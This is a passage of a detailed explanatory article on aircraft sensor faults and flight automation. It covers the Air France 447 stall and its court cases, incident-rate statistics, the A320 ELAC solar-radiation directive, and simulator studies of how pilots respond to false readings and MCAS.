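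The automatic trim followed the pilot's stick inputs and moved the stabilizer from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. Unlike MCAS, it reinforced what the pilot was doing. The A330 also has a control law for abnormal attitudes, which stops automatic trimming. The flight control computers had rejected all three air data sources, so only inertial measurements such as bank angle could have triggered this law, and these never reached its limits.

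The left-seat pilot took control at 02:11:37, but his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later and did not identify the stall either. When he returned, the aircraft was descending through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40°.

The view from the cockpit could be deceptive. At 02:14:28, when the last values were recorded, the nose was 16° above the horizon, but the aircraft was sinking at 10,912 feet per minute (108 knots) with a ground speed of 107 knots. Its path was therefore about 45° below the horizon, which gives an angle of attack of about 61°, assuming still air.

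### A warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning that remains in alternate law depends on airspeed as well as angle of attack. Let α be the highest valid angle-of-attack reading, θ(M) the warning threshold at Mach number M, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ the three measured airspeeds. The warning sounds when

α > θ(M) and at least one of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is 60 knots or more.

The threshold θ(M) decreases as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high speed. Airbus added the speed condition because a vane needs enough airflow to measure the angle reliably, and without that condition the warning might sound for no reason.

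False airspeeds interfered with the first part of this rule early in the flight's last minutes. The warning sounded for about a second at 02:10:10 and again, more briefly, at 02:10:13. The BEA calculated that it should have continued until about 02:10:15 and sounded again from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. It probably stayed silent because all three Mach numbers were too low by then, which raised the threshold to about 10°.

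The left-seat pilot asked "What is that?", perhaps about the stall warning, which may have been too short for him to identify. He may also have thought the aircraft was still in normal law, in which a stall warning would make little sense.

After the aircraft stalled, its angle of attack rose above 40°. At such angles, air no longer flows straight into the pitot tubes, so they measure far too little pressure. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the computers marked all three angle-of-attack readings as invalid. The stall warning, which had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the right-seat pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the angle decreased, the measured speeds became valid, and the warning returned.

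This reversal could easily have discouraged a recovery, but there is limited direct evidence that it did. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and the BEA found that two of those restarts correlated with a nose-up input by the right-seat pilot. The warning had already sounded for almost a minute without either pilot mentioning it, so its later silence cannot explain how the aircraft stalled. By the time it stopped, only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation might still have recovered.

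Several other things help explain why the crew did not react to the long warning. An alert that the aircraft had left its selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning began. According to research cited by the BEA, people under a heavy workload can fail to register an alarm, particularly when it seems to conflict with what they see. Other A330 and A340 crews who had encountered iced pitot tubes also found the stall warning surprising, and many thought it inconsistent with the situation.

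The pilots may also have feared that they were flying too fast. They had been trained to regard excessive speed as a serious risk, and one of the failure messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. When the right-hand tube thawed, the airspeed computed from it rose suddenly. The computers treated the rise as acceleration, so an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead pointed too high just as the stall warning began. The right-seat pilot later reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes, which would have been a sensible response to an overspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that shaking, noise and misleading guidance may have led him to believe he was in one.

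### Flight director bars that came back

The misleading guidance came from the flight director, which draws two bars on each pilot's main display to show how to follow a chosen path. The horizontal bar guides pitch. The bars disappear when fewer than two air data sources seem valid, but the flight director stays on. When two sources have agreed again for about a second, the bars return without any action by the crew. The checklist for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but neither pilot called for it.

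The bars returned several times, and mostly with a new target:

| Time | Target for pitch | State of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:17–02:10:21 | Cruise altitude | Climbing away from it |
| 02:10:26–02:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 ft/min | Near 37,000 ft and losing speed |
| 02:10:42–02:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Still climbing |
| 02:10:47–02:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Stall warning from 02:10:51, then falling |
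| 02:12:52–02:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Falling in a stall |

The flight director had apparently adopted the rate at which the aircraft was climbing when the bars returned, 6,000 feet per minute. Neither pilot had chosen that rate. From 02:10:26 to 02:10:36, the left and standby airspeeds were both wrong. Any two of the three sources included at least one of these, so if two agreed, both were wrong. The agreement test accepted them because they matched, just as the A321's computers accepted two frozen vanes.

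After 02:10:47 the left and right airspeeds were accurate, but the flight director bars became more dangerous because a flight director holding a steady climb commands more nose-up pitch as the aircraft slows and starts to sink. The commands were correct for the flight director's inputs and target, but the crew had not set that target and did not comment on it.

The BEA found that the flight director bars may have influenced the pilot, but not that they controlled his actions. The recorder did not show where he was looking. At first, he tried to lower the nose, as the pitch bar indicated. The bar then indicated nose-up, and he did not lower the nose enough to stop the climb. The bar may have discouraged him from lowering it further, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes. But it cannot explain the original climb, because no bars were displayed between 02:10:08 and 02:10:17, when the pitch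 was rising towards 11°.

### Crew, training, probes or handover

The final report describes the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the inconsistent airspeeds and their effects on the automation, and the other five concern the crew. On its own, the list supports Airbus's argument in court that the pilots lost an aircraft they could have flown. The simulation also supports it. The false readings lasted about a minute, and the safest response was to hold a normal pitch and thrust and do little else.

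But the investigators also concluded that, for parts of the sequence, another crew would have behaved in much the same way. Any pilot would naturally have been surprised three seconds after the disconnection, and crews in 17 similar events seldom called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. It is harder to say whether other crews would have made the sustained nose-up inputs, since those 17 flights did not end in a crash.

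Inadequate training is a strong explanation for why the crew missed the procedure. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but crews trained for the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, and the exercise did not reproduce the many failure messages that appeared over the Atlantic. Air France had also split Airbus's procedure in two. Pilots were to carry out the first part from memory if the fault dangerously affected the flight, a condition that crews tended to associate with nearby terrain. If they judged that it did not, they were left with the second part, which did not remind them to switch off the automation. None of the three had practical training in flying by hand at high altitude after such a surprise.

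The pitot probes started the sequence, and better ones might have prevented it. But the aircraft's systems should have been able to tolerate a temporary loss of airspeed data, and the computers detected a problem almost immediately. The weakness was in the information the crew received. The computers had a check designed for iced pitot tubes, but they displayed no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. The pilots heard the autopilot disconnect, which was far more noticeable than the changing speed, and had to infer the cause from a list of secondary failures. They also lost the marker on the airspeed scale that normally shows where the stall warning will begin.

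Disconnecting the autopilot was reasonable, but the handover was poor because the pilots had to act urgently without the diagnosis they needed. The fault was temporary, and their handling of the aircraft led to the stall, but the information and training they had received made confusion likely.

### An acquittal and a conviction

French prosecutors pursued Airbus and Air France for involuntary manslaughter. They had to prove negligence and show how it caused the crash, as Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) explains. In April 2023, the Paris criminal court acquitted both companies. It found carelessness and recognised their civil liability, but held that nobody had demonstrated a certain causal link to the accident, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but appealed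 against the acquittal.

The appeal was a new trial in which the judges examined the evidence from the beginning, according to To Vima's *Ένοχες για ανθρωποκτονία Airbus και Air France 17 χρόνια μετά* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each the maximum of €225,000. A Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on Swiftair four months later.

The appeal judges said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. They attributed the crash to faults that Airbus and Air France had accumulated over a long period. Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of pitot tube failures and had not properly informed the airlines. Air France had given its pilots unsuitable training and had paid too little attention to repeated icing incidents, according to Boursorama. The judges concluded that the crew was therefore not adequately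 prepared for an extremely complex failure. They accepted that the pilots might have made errors, but the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that "nothing can be held against them". The court declared the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

The pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment. It had joined the case to argue that the accident came from technical, operational and organisational failures as well as the crew's actions, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*.

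Airbus's lawyer, Simon Ndiaye, said the decision had nothing to do with justice, the law or safety. The company argued that it contradicted the prosecutors' submissions, a judge's 2019 dismissal of the case and the 2023 acquittal, according to Boursorama's *Airbus se pourvoit en cassation après sa condamnation*. The argument about the prosecutors holds only for the first trial, because at the second they asked for the maximum fine. Air France said it regretted the ruling and noted that the courts had twice rejected its criminal liability, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*.

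The BEA, which does not assign blame, lists the pilots' inputs because different inputs would probably have saved the aircraft. A criminal court decides whether a defendant broke a legal duty and whether the breach caused the deaths. The judges could therefore absolve the pilots of fault without disputing that the right-seat pilot raised the nose. The phrase "solely and entirely responsible" refers to legal responsibility and would conflict with the recorded data if read as an account of how the aircraft stalled.

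The two courts agreed that the companies had been at fault and disagreed mainly about causation. The experience of other crews partly supports each court. Those crews had also rarely used the right procedure, so confusion on Air France 447 was foreseeable, as the appeal judges held. But they survived, which makes it harder to say with certainty that poor preparation caused this crash.

Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, on the day of the verdict. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, urged them not to continue, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. The appeals concern points of law and will not re-examine what happened in the cockpit. Lawyers expected them to take years, and they still appeared to be open in early October 2026.

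## Incident records: how often such faults occur and how they usually end

Airbus later counted 32 A330 and A340 flights before Air France 447 on which ice had probably blocked at least two pitot tubes. None of those flights crashed, so a collection of accident reports would include only Air France 447.

Let F mean that a flight has a false reading and A that it ends in an accident. Accident reports help to estimate P(F | A), the share of accidents that involve a false reading. To judge how dangerous such a reading is, engineers need P(A | F), the chance that it leads to an accident. The two are related by Bayes' theorem:

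P(A | F) = P(F | A) P(A) / P(F).

Estimates of P(F), the probability of a false reading on any flight, have to rely mostly on records of flights that landed safely, which are much less complete than accident records.

### Thirteen losses of airspeed

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise, from five airlines, for which it had both crew reports and recorded data. All occurred in cloud and turbulence near storms. The autopilot disconnected every time, and 12 of the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

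Every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, except during five deliberate descents that followed stall warnings. One of those descents was 3,500 feet. All the crews later regained the use of the autopilot and autothrust.

The investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, or even the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Two crews thought the angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent. The pilots mostly kept a normal cruise attitude or descended, and the fault cleared. Thirteen flights are a small sample, though. If about a fifth of all crews used the procedure, a random sample of 13 would include no crew that had used it about 5% of the time.

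The BEA compared 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Some crews in these events said they had not used the unreliable airspeed procedure because the number of warnings had made it hard to choose a procedure. Others had no doubt that the airspeeds were wrong, so a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed did not seem to apply.

Some of the automation kept using the bad airspeed readings. On two of the 13 flights, the autothrust stayed engaged and the engines' fan speed fluctuated between 48% and 100%. Two crews re-engaged an autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

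The investigators left a rougher flight by the Brazilian airline TAM out of the 13 cases because they had no crew report. On 12 November 2003, ice affected at least two pitot tubes on the airline's A330 at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. Stall warnings followed, and the crew pushed the nose down hard. In four minutes the load on the aircraft ranged from 1.96 g to −0.26 g, and the angle of attack reached 10°. In later tests under conditions close to those of Air France 447, the shaking at about that angle deterred Airbus pilots from increasing it further. The TAM aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet, so the flight would look uneventful from a record of altitude alone.

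Ice can also disrupt pitot tubes on newer aircraft. On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar Boeing 787 flying from Melbourne to Singapore entered a region of high ice content that affected all three of its independent pitot sources, according to AeroInside's *Jetstar B788 near Darwin on Dec 21st 2015*. The flight controls switched to a secondary mode without the autopilot. ATSB (2017) praised the crew for promptly applying the checklists.

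### Events that nobody had reported

Airbus's count of 32 appears in the BEA's second interim report on Air France 447, along with evidence of how incomplete such counts are. Several of the events came to light only after the crash had prompted a closer look:

| Who was counting | Events known without the closer look | Events known by late 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus, flights before Air France 447 | 20 | 32 |
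| Air France | 9 | 15 |
| Another airline, A330 flights since June 2006 | 4 | 14 |

The two airlines found their extra events by searching recorded flight data. At the second airline, crews had detected and reported only 4 of the 14 events. The BEA gives several reasons for such gaps. Crews may not recognise a brief fault, especially in turbulence, and an airline's reports may not reach the manufacturer or the authorities. Not every airline analyses its flight data, and those that do keep it for a limited time.

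Under-reporting makes a fault look more dangerous than it is. If crews report only a fraction r of h harmless events, while all a accidents become known, the apparent share of events that end in an accident is

a / (a + rh),

whereas the true share is a / (a + h). Before the crash, Airbus knew of 20 harmless icing events. Adding Air France 447 gives one accident in 21 events, or 4.8%. If every airline had missed as many as the second one in the table, the 20 would stand for about 70, and the share would be 1.4%. Even that figure may be too high, because the count stops at the crash that prompted it.

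Harmless outcomes can also mislead the people who assess the risk. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 of these events, nine of which occurred in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. It kept the failure in the "major" class, which did not require it to notify the authority. According to the BEA, that classification was based on the assumption that crews were trained in the unreliable-airspeed procedure. But the 13 flights suggest that crews did not use the procedure.

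In December 2008, Airbus could not explain to EASA why lost-airspeed events had increased. In March 2009, EASA decided not to require new pitot probes. On 26 May 2009, five days before Air France 447 took off, an A330 lost valid airspeeds at 39,000 feet on the same route, between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, the flight controls switched to alternate law, and the stall warning sounded.

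Comparing probes by event counts also requires adjusting for how much each model was flown. Of the 32 flights, 26 had the same model of Thales probe as Air France 447 and only one had the Goodrich 0851HL, but the more common model would have more events even if the two were equally good. The ATSB compared rates and found substantially fewer events with the Goodrich probe than with others previously approved for the A330 and A340. Even so, one Australian A330 with Goodrich probes lost valid airspeeds twice in 2009.

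### Failures of angle-of-attack sensors

The FAA keeps a database of service difficulty reports, which describe technical faults found on aircraft. CNN (2019) counted at least 216 reports since 2004, or roughly 14 a year, of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. About a fifth concerned Boeing aircraft. HeraldNet, a news site in Washington state, found more than 50 reports of problems on US commercial aircraft over five years, or roughly 10 a year, and no accidents.

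Ice, lightning, birds and poor installation were among the causes of sensor faults, according to the NZ Herald's account of CNN's findings. Some faulty sensors set off stall warnings that led pilots to abandon take-offs or make emergency landings. In one case, the crew of a Boeing 737-800 declared an emergency after reporting that the angle of attack and airspeed readings had failed.

These numbers do not give a rate of false readings. A sensor that a mechanic adjusted on the ground may never have misled a computer in flight, and a wrong reading that nobody noticed produces no report. Pilots also did not report most of the false height readings on the Amsterdam aircraft. Calculating a rate would also require the number of hours the counted aircraft flew.

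Searching flight data avoids relying on pilots' reports. Boeing reports in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that its engineers searched several million records from 737 MAX and older 737 flights and found every case of angle-of-attack sensor failure. Boeing used these cases to assess new monitoring software and claims that the software would have caught them all. But Boeing does not give the number or rate of failures. The search could also find only failures that met its criteria, so it might have missed a small constant error.

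The FAA said it knew of earlier failures of these sensors and considered such incidents when evaluating designs, according to a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Records Show Sensors Linked to Boeing 737 Max Crashes Vulnerable to Failure* (2019). But the consequences of a failure depend on how the aircraft uses the reading. Older 737s had no MCAS, so their long record of safe landings was little evidence of how dangerous the same fault would be on the MAX.

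### False positions from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation can give an aircraft a false reading even when all its equipment works. Spoofing imitates the satellite signals, so the receiver may calculate a false position and label it as valid. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the receiver will usually report that it has lost its position.

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground. If the position is false, the system may issue a pull-up warning over flat land or open sea, or give no warning near a mountain. A second receiver gives little protection against spoofing, a common-cause failure, because the same transmission reaches both receivers. The inertial part of an ADIRU is a better check because it tracks position without radio signals, although its errors grow with time.

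How often these false readings occur depends largely on where people operate jammers and spoofers and where airlines fly. A year with few false readings on one route therefore doesn't reliably predict how many will occur there the following year.

### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth, clear air at 35,000 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the nose-down movement probably occurred as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), and the autopilot corrected it after four to five seconds.

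The suspected cause was corrupted data in an ELAC, not a failed sensor. This computer turns commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Radiation can corrupt data by flipping a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. In the earlier notation, the controller K may have issued the wrong command for a true reading y, in which case comparing more sensors would not have helped.

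JetBlue's service difficulty report did not identify this problem. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, it described an uncommanded pitch-down and named ELAC 2 as the cause. Mechanics replaced the computer, found no further faults in tests, and returned the aircraft to service. Anyone counting such reports would have recorded the incident as a single faulty component.

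Four weeks later, Airbus warned operators that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, allowing only a few ferry flights without passengers. The FAA issued its own emergency directive the same day.

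The action covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family, according to market sources cited in Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός για 6.000 Airbus λόγω ευπάθειας στο λογισμικό ελέγχου*. About two-thirds of them could be fixed in around two hours by reverting to earlier software, while hundreds of others might need new hardware (Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*). Thales, which makes the ELAC, said that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question.

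Airbus said its analysis of the incident found that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. That establishes a vulnerability but does not prove that radiation struck this computer on this flight. In its text, the NTSB calls the ELAC's software design "a possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. As of August 2026, the NTSB still listed its investigation as ongoing and had not determined a probable cause.

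### Why rare combinations have no reliable rate

Few false sensor readings lead to accidents, and crews usually recover. The evidence is strongest for brief losses of airspeed readings in cruise, when a crew can often hold a normal attitude and wait for the readings to return. Incident counts are much less useful for estimating how often several faults will occur together.

If a fleet flies N hours without a given event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour (at 95% confidence). To show from experience alone that a catastrophic failure meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without one. If 6,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take nearly 170 years. At the time of the Qantas 72 investigation, the A330 and A340 fleets together had flown less than a hundredth of the hours needed.

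Engineers can instead estimate the rate of each fault and multiply the rates, but this works only if the faults are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three pitot tubes ices up on one flight in 1,000. If they ice up independently, all three will be blocked on one flight in a billion. If the same cloud affects them all, and each further tube has an even chance of icing up once the previous one has, all three will be blocked on one flight in 4,000. On all 32 flights on Airbus's list, at least two tubes probably iced up.

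The underlying rates can also change. Airbus's list has 11 events in 2008 and 10 in the first five months of 2009. Older events may be missing because airlines no longer had the data, but missing data cannot explain the whole increase, since Airbus had noticed it before the crash of Air France 447 prompted anyone to search for past events. An average over the whole period would have understated the risk when that flight took off.

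Whether a sensor fault leads to an accident may also depend on how the crew responds. The TAM pilots pulled back as the autopilot disconnected, as the right-seat pilot on Air France 447 did, but they then pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded. A database that records only a blocked probe and a safe landing cannot show how many other crews came as close to a stall.

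## Simulator tests: how pilots cope with false readings

In a simulator, researchers can give each pilot the same fault and record every movement of the controls. Manufacturers use such tests to justify relying on pilots as a safeguard. Boeing did this for MCAS, and the results helped class an unwanted activation as "major" rather than something more severe.

### What Boeing simulated

Boeing tested pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column grow heavier and watch the nose drop. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause, so it did not feed a false angle of attack into the simulator.

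On a real MAX, the false reading that activates MCAS also triggers the stick shaker and the alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. Boeing's tests included none of these warnings, which are much of what makes the fault confusing, and neither did the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed. On both accident flights, the stick shaker started around lift-off, well before MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The Lion Air crew that landed safely the night before the airline's crash worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

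Boeing made four assumptions about pilots, which it applies to flight controls on all its models:

- They readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to relieve any extra force on the column.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Its flight test guide, for example, told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to reduce control forces.

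Boeing also concluded that crews would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and cut power to the trim motor. But MCAS trimmed in separate movements lasting up to about ten seconds. The crew of Lion Air 610 countered more than 20 of these movements, much as the third assumption predicted, but never treated the problem as a runaway. The Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabilizer.

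In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, according to the NTSB, and Boeing kept the "major" classification. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* states that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments on the updated logic. Both accounts can be true if pilots flew the new version but nobody repeated the wider analysis. That June, a Boeing engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, apart from the risk that a pilot could fight MCAS and eventually end up badly out of trim.

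### The four-second assumption

The guidance quoted by the NTSB does not define "immediate" in seconds. Boeing assumed that a pilot would identify a runaway stabilizer and begin correcting it within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) attributes the same figure to federal guidelines.

Boeing also knew that a ten-second delay in responding could be fatal. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In a July 2015 document, Boeing gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and explained that, after more than ten, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Boeing called the slow case a "scenario", so the pilot may have waited on purpose. It updated the document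 six times by 2018 but never gave this information to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

The version of MCAS that airlines flew moved the stabilizer at 0.27° per second, so a pilot who responded after four seconds had to undo about 1.1° of movement. A pilot who responded after ten seconds had to undo the whole movement of about 2.5°, in an aircraft that was already descending or harder to hold level. The captain of Ethiopian 302 began trimming 12 to 14 seconds after the first activation started.

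In July 2019, the FAA ran a simulator test to find out whether pilots could react quickly enough to the faulty software, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020). An FAA safety inspector told the Senate Commerce Committee that just before the test, Boeing officials had reminded the two FAA test pilots to "get right on that pickle switch", meaning the electric trim switch. The inspector also ran an informal test with three randomly selected crews who were training in a simulator of the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX. The NG simulator had no MCAS, so the inspector simulated a trim motor malfunction.

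| Test | Who was tested | Time to react or identify the fault | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, typical result | Number not given | about 4 s | Not given |
| Boeing, slow case | One test pilot | more than 10 s | Could not stop the overspeed |
| FAA, July 2019 | Two test pilots | about 4 s and 16 s | Not given |
| Inspector's informal test | Three crews | 7, 9 and 11 s | 49, 53 and 62 s |

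The Senate committee concluded that Boeing had coached the test pilots and that officials had decided the outcome in advance. The FAA replied that the committee's report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations", according to DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized*. Another FAA employee confirmed the inspector's account of the July test, but government lawyers stopped a third employee, whom the committee believed to be the slower pilot, from answering questions about it. The committee's report also places the test more than a year after the second crash, which conflicts with the July 2019 date. If the pilots were coached, the 16-second result is even more worrying, because that pilot had just heard what to do.

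Tests this small cannot show that slow responses are rare enough. Suppose that false activations occur at the highest rate permitted for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and that the aircraft is lost whenever the crew responds too slowly. If q is the share of crews who do, the rate of fatal accidents is

10⁻⁵ × q.

This stays below the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure only if no more than one crew in 10,000 is too slow. Demonstrating that directly, with 95% confidence, would require testing about 30,000 crews without any of them responding too slowly. A typical reaction time of four seconds is little help in estimating how long the slowest crew in 10,000 would take.

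The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It made seven recommendations to the FAA but did not propose a different pilot response time. It recommended that the FAA have Boeing, and then other manufacturers, reassess any design that relies on immediate pilot action, taking every possible alert into account. It also recommended that the FAA tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it called on the FAA to set standards for systems that show crews which action to take first, and to require airliners to have them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

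Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time had been wrong, CBS News reported. In September 2020, a panel of 737 pilots met at an airport near London to evaluate the proposed training, according to the television station KTVQ. Two months later, the FAA cleared the MAX to carry passengers again, subject to design changes and new training requirements (WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*). Good results from crews on the modified aircraft would not show that the original assumptions had been reasonable, because the redesigned MCAS no longer acted on a single faulty vane.

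### An unexpected stall

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues had 20 airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flight hours, fly the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half flew the unexpected stall first, so practice could not explain any difference between the two. Boeing's and the FAA's tests did not compare pilots who expected a fault with pilots who did not.

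The pilots first practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. The researchers then told them that the next part of the experiment would be about spatial disorientation, in which pilots misjudge their own motion. For the surprise stall, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. As the pilot looked away from the instruments, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot's knowledge.

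The researchers scored each recovery on four points taken from the FAA's standard procedure:

| Step | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push enough, for long enough, to end the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
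| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay came from looking away. All the pilots recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 feet when prepared.

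The scoring was strict. One pilot pushed the column fully forward but failed the second step because he rolled the wings level at the same time. Still, the results show that reaction time is an incomplete measure, since the surprised pilots acted after about four seconds on average but most did not follow the recommended order.

The hidden trim is also relevant to Boeing's assumption that pilots readily notice an unwanted stabilizer movement. In a questionnaire afterwards, all 20 pilots said they had not noticed any change in trim. This shows that pilots may not recognize the cause of a heavy column or a moving nose when something else could explain it. However, the simulator's trim wheels were silent and the aircraft was stalling, so pilots might still notice a trim wheel turning noisily beside them.

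Earlier experiments had similar results but weaker designs. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found, according to Landman and colleagues, that pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events and had difficulty applying procedures they had learned. However, Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Schroeder and colleagues (2014) found similar difficulties but had no control condition, so they could not separate the effect of surprise from that of task difficulty.

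### A false stall alarm

One recent experiment included a false reading much like the one on Ethiopian 302. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. In one scenario, a bird struck the angle-of-attack sensor soon after take-off and set off a continuous stall alarm and a stick shaker. The aircraft was flying normally, so the pilot did not need to correct anything.

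The researchers measured how much attention the pilots had left. The pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The table gives the change from each pilot's performance on the runway:

| Scenario | Extra time per answer | Change in correct answers | Surprise (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 0.13 s | −2 percentage points | 1.9 |
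| False stall alarm after take-off | 0.29 s | −10 points | 4.3 |
| Normal landing | 0.09 s | −2 points | 1.8 |
| Main flight display goes black before landing | 0.17 s | −2 points | 3.9 |
| Engine failure after take-off | 0.46 s | −30 points | 4.0 |

The pilots found the false stall alarm the most surprising of the eight scenarios. Their answers stayed slower throughout the 28 seconds that the researchers measured, but slowed only briefly when the main display went black. A black screen is an obvious failure, and the pilots could turn to a backup display or look outside. With the false stall alarm, they had to decide whether the aircraft was really stalling. That difference may explain part of the result, but so may the alarm's continuing noise, and the experiment did not separate the two.

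Chen and colleagues distinguished surprise, a mismatch with expectations, from startle, a sudden physical and emotional reaction to a possible threat. Across all the scenarios, pilots' answers were 0.049 seconds slower for each additional point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots. This result is compatible with the stall experiment, because answering a simple question about a number is a different task from choosing and carrying out a recovery procedure.

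### What simulators leave out

Pilots in a simulator know their lives are not at risk. In the stall experiment, they rated their anxiety at 3.3 out of 10 when they expected the stall and 4.1 when it surprised them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both cases. Landman and colleagues warned that the much greater stress of a real emergency could severely affect performance.

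It is also hard to make a fault completely unexpected. The researchers had to invent a second experiment to mislead their pilots, and even then the pilots were in a research simulator shortly after practising stalls. Chen's pilots faced six abnormal events in about two hours, while an airline pilot may go years without one.

Simulators can reproduce some physical forces better than others. Motors can make a control column heavy, but the cabin has little room to move. The simulator in the stall experiment could travel 2 metres vertically. To make a pilot weightless, it would have to fall freely, and a fall through a height h lasts

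t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 2/9.81) ≈ 0.64 seconds,

without leaving any distance in which to stop. In the final dive of a real accident, such forces can last for many seconds. The simulator could also work as a centrifuge, which can sustain higher loads, but the researchers did not use that function. The recoveries took about 22 seconds, so they did not test endurance either. The crew of Ethiopian 302 had to pull hard on the column for two and a half minutes.

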